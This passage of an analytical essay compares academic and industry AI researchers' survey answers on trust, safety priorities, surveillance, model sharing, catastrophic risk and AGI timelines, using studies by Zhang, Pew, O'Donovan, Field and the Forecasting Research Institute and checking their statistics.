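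The gap for scientific associations is one of 21 comparisons, and chance alone would put about one of them past the 5% threshold. The most striking gap is also the most likely to be partly due to luck. Holm's correction accounts for this by testing the p-values in order from smallest to largest. The smallest must fall below 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, here 0.05/21 ≈ 0.0024, which requires a gap of about 3.04 standard errors. If it passes, the next smallest is tested against a slightly higher threshold, and so on until one fails. The gap for scientific associations has the smallest p-value, about 0.004, and fails the first test, so none of the 21 gaps in trust is significant after the correction.

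The correction reduces false positives but can also miss real differences, and it seems to miss some here. The 2021 paper gives separate academic and industry means for 44 items: 13 issues, 21 organisations, three military or intelligence uses of AI and seven aspects of research that people might share. Eight of the 44 gaps are at least two standard errors wide, when chance alone would produce about two. Because the same people answered many of these questions, chance gaps are more likely to occur in clusters, so eight is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, academics and company researchers probably differ on at least one item, even though no single gap is reliable on its own.

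### Averages across all the questions

Zhang and colleagues also ran regressions that pool the answers, so they have far more data than any single item provides. Their trust regression uses 2,288 ratings from 434 people and controls for the organisation rated and the respondent's gender, country of first degree and place of work. On a scale from 0 to 3, working in industry was associated with 0.047 points less trust than working in neither sector (standard error 0.076), and working in academia with 0.023 points more (0.079). The difference between academics and industry researchers was therefore 0.07 points.

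The standard error of that difference depends on how the two estimates vary together, which the paper does not report. It can be at most the sum of the two standard errors, and even then the 95% interval would stay within 0.4 points. The same regression did detect differences by country. People with first degrees from the United States were 0.36 points less trusting than people with first degrees from China, and that result remained statistically significant after the correction.

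This is better evidence of similarity than the survey provides on timelines, but only for trust in general, because a single coefficient covers everything from the United Nations to the Chinese military. If industry researchers trusted the US military more and Amazon less, as the table suggests they may, those differences would partly cancel out. The pooled regression on the importance of issues has the same limitation. Its coefficients are −0.021 (standard error 0.071) for industry and −0.074 (0.072) for academia, again with no sign of a gap.

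Of all respondents, 68% wanted safety research to have a higher priority than it had then. The regression on that question, which uses a scale from −2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more"), gives coefficients of −0.162 for industry (standard error 0.148) and −0.154 for academia (0.165), a difference of less than a hundredth of a point. With only 284 respondents, the estimate is imprecise and could be compatible with a true gap as large as 0.6 points. The gender difference was larger, with men 0.48 points lower than women and others. Academics and industry researchers were about equally familiar with safety research, at 2.22 and 2.31 on a scale from 0 to 4.

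### Surveillance and sharing models

Industry researchers were more opposed than academic researchers to colleagues in their country building surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, at −0.54 compared with −0.19. The gap is 2.2 standard errors, below the 2.4 that Holm's correction requires when comparing the sectors on three military and intelligence uses. The sectors were within 0.02 points of each other on the other two uses, lethal autonomous weapons and military logistics.

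Industry researchers also gave more importance to data privacy and to preventing AI-assisted surveillance from violating civil liberties. Three related gaps are more persuasive than one, and people who handle user data at work might well think harder about its misuse. But region could partly explain the gap on surveillance work. People with first degrees from Europe opposed such work much more than people with first degrees from Asia (−0.52 and −0.03), and there may have been a slightly higher share of Europeans among the 77 industry respondents. Zhang and colleagues did not publish a regression that would separate the effects of workplace and region.

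Academics favored sharing trained models more than industry researchers did, scoring 3.54 compared with 3.05, where 3 means that researchers "are encouraged to share". Zhang and colleagues report no significant differences between the sectors on sharing. This gap is 2.1 standard errors and would need to be about 2.7 to pass the correction for seven items. Still, the pattern across the items is suggestive. Academics scored higher on sharing trained models, training data, code and algorithms, all of which a competitor could use directly. The sectors were almost identical on sharing results and descriptions of methods, which a company loses less by giving away. Of all the differences in the survey, this one most resembles a conflict between openness and an employer's commercial interests.

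## Panels, polls and interviews that separate company and university respondents

In later studies, company and university experts differ most in their views of companies. The clearest figures come from the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, Pew surveyed 1,013 people in the United States whose work or research relates to AI and asked how confident they were that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence, compared with 39% of experts at private companies.

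### Confidence in companies and hopes for AI

Pew invited authors and speakers from 21 conferences. These included research meetings such as NeurIPS and trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York, so the survey could reach company staff who seldom publish. People in paid work were classified by their primary job, which avoided the double counting in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. Universities employed 66% of respondents (about 669 people) and private companies employed 21% (about 213).

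| Answer | University | Company | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% | 5.5 |
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 55% | 63% | 2.1 |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US over 20 years | 17% | 10% | 2.8 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% | 2.3 |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 12% | 1.1 |
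| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 75% | 80% | 1.6 |

The last column is calculated as if both groups were random samples, but only 12% of the people on Pew's list answered, and Pew presents the results as the views of those respondents alone. Still, the 21-point gap in confidence (95% interval roughly 13 to 29) is much too large to be due to chance variation in who was sampled.

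The two groups had similar confidence in the government, so company staff were not simply more trusting in general. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, however, industry researchers trusted companies no more than academics did. That survey and Pew's differ in too many ways to show that opinions have diverged since then. Zhang and colleagues asked about named companies and invited only authors at two research conferences, while Pew asked about US companies in general and included people from trade events.

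The other gaps are smaller, but company staff are more hopeful in all of them. Gender could explain part of this, since 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. But the share of men would have to be about 30 points higher in companies than in universities to explain the whole eight-point gap on that question (8 divided by the 27-point gap between men and women). Only 21% of the sample were women, which is too few for the two workplaces to differ that much.

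A larger international survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It covered 4,260 researchers who had written AI papers and was conducted in the summer of 2024. Respondents at firms were more likely than those at universities to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But industry researchers did not always take the industry's side. Among them, 43% wanted AI companies to get creators' explicit permission before training on their work, nearly the same as the 47% of academics.

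Company respondents were also more likely to name hype as their main worry about AI (7% compared with 4%). O'Donovan and colleagues report the same p-value, 0.00002, for this gap, a gap on environmental harm and an unrelated gap on privacy, so at least one of the three values is probably a misprint. With groups this large, though, the gap on hype would still be about three standard errors.

### Catastrophic risk

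Pew came closest to asking about catastrophe when it asked whether AI would cause "major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. Of all the experts, 20% thought this extremely or very likely and 46% thought it unlikely. Pew's tables by employer omit this question. "Major harm" could mean something far short of extinction.

Only 3% of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk as their main worry. This reveals little about how likely respondents thought it was, since someone who gives extinction a 10% chance might still name misinformation because it is already happening. The categories were also narrow. Other respondents named alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) or human disempowerment (1%), so as many as 10% may have had existential risk or something related as their main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues compared worries by sector and reported differences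 on hype, jobs and the environment, but none on existential risk. This suggests that they found no significant gap on existential risk, but they did not publish the figures.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the only one of these studies that gives separate results for academics and industry on catastrophic risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. Respondents classified themselves by their current work and rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

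| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry respondents were slightly less worried than academics on the first two statements, but slightly more receptive to worry on the third and to safety work on the fourth. None of these differences is reliable. Every industry average in Field's results is a whole number of fourteenths (3.57 is 50/14, for example), which implies that only 14 people from industry rated the statements. The academic averages fit a group of 55. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, where answers had a standard deviation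 of 1.19, the standard error of the difference is then:

1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/55) ≈ 0.36

The observed gap is 0.30, less than one standard error. The gap between academics and safety researchers is 1.70, which is significant even with apparently only seven safety researchers. Most of them came through a single AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, so their concern is unsurprising.

The "safety researcher" category also complicates the comparison of workplaces. Someone who works on safety at an AI company could choose it instead of "industry", which would remove some of the most worried company employees from the industry average. To compare employers, an analyst would need to record each person's employer and research topic separately.

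Field's results suggest that respondents' knowledge of safety research may matter more than their employer. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with its concepts. Of the academics, 70% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Reading such arguments may make people more worried, but people who already think the risk is negligible also have little reason to read them.

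### Frontier laboratories are a small part of industry

Frontier laboratories are the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Their staff are the most likely to see powerful systems first, but surveys usually combine them with everyone else in the private sector. The conferences Pew sampled from included events on finance, healthcare and computer hardware, so a "company" respondent might build fraud-detection software for a bank. If a tenth of Pew's company respondents worked at frontier laboratories, that would be 21 people, and the 95% confidence interval for an opinion held by half of them would extend more than 20 percentage points in each direction.

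For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger deliberately recruited from frontier laboratories. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 leading researchers, including people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. They asked about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI automates AI research, the research produces better AI, and progress accelerates. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

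The interviewees broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, and would gradually go from assistants to autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical than frontier laboratory researchers that growth would become explosive.

Laboratory staff may know something that outsiders don't, or people who believe in explosive growth may be more likely to join laboratories. The 25 interviews are not enough to distinguish these explanations or to estimate how common either view of explosive growth is. People who agree to be interviewed about intelligence explosions probably take the idea more seriously than colleagues who decline.

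Interviews are better than surveys at showing which step of an argument people disagree about. A survey that asked only for the date of AGI might have found that academics gave later dates, without showing that they expected much the same progress in coding and mathematics. The interviews also suggest that people can doubt explosive growth and still worry about the risks. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as a top risk, so some of the sceptical academics may well have been among them.

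Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts who had answered its survey, choosing them to represent a range of ethnic groups, genders and job sectors. One interviewee from a private company thought that companies had a great deal of responsibility, but doubted that it had much influence on what they pursued or how quickly they released it. This is only one insider's reason for the distrust that 39% of company respondents expressed in the survey.

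Polling the whole staff of one frontier laboratory would give a larger sample than interviews. But if the staff expected faster progress than the general public did, the gap could reflect their knowledge of AI, their work at that company, or the traits that led them to apply there, among other things. University AI researchers would be a more useful comparison group than the public because they have much of the same technical knowledge but different employers.

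### Current expert timelines

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects new forecasts every month from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts about world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's latest timelines, from a survey held in April and May 2026.

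The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

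The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it does not. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date at about 2057. This is close to the 2060 from the 2019 survey, but it doesn't show that opinion has stayed the same, because the 2019 definition included physical work and required machines only to beat the median worker.

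Panelists were also predicting what the panel would agree on, and a majority might not recognise AGI until some time after it first existed. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discuss an earlier error involving a question that asked panelists to predict the panel's judgement. The institute revised its report as a result.

The Forecasting Research Institute does not separate its experts' forecasts by industry and academia. The experts also include economists and policy researchers, so their median date of 2050 is not a median for AI researchers alone. The superforecasters, who were selected for forecasting skill rather than for work on AI, gave a similar median date of 2047. This is some evidence against the idea that the expert date merely reflects the enthusiasm of people in the field.

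Unlike a one-off poll, LEAP returns to the same people. Experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Both averages cover the same experts, so a change in who answered can't explain the increase. If enough panelists changed employers during the panel's planned three years, the institute could see whether their forecasts changed too.

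The second advantage is that panelists explain their forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in total. An analyst could use these explanations to check whether company and university experts rely on different evidence or draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

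Some of the forecasts are also short-term enough to score. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a benchmark from the AI evaluation organisation METR, which measures how long a software task, in human working time, AI can complete with 80% success. The median expert expected the record to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the institute published such forecasts by employer, outsiders could test whether frontier laboratory staff predict AI progress more accurately than academics do.
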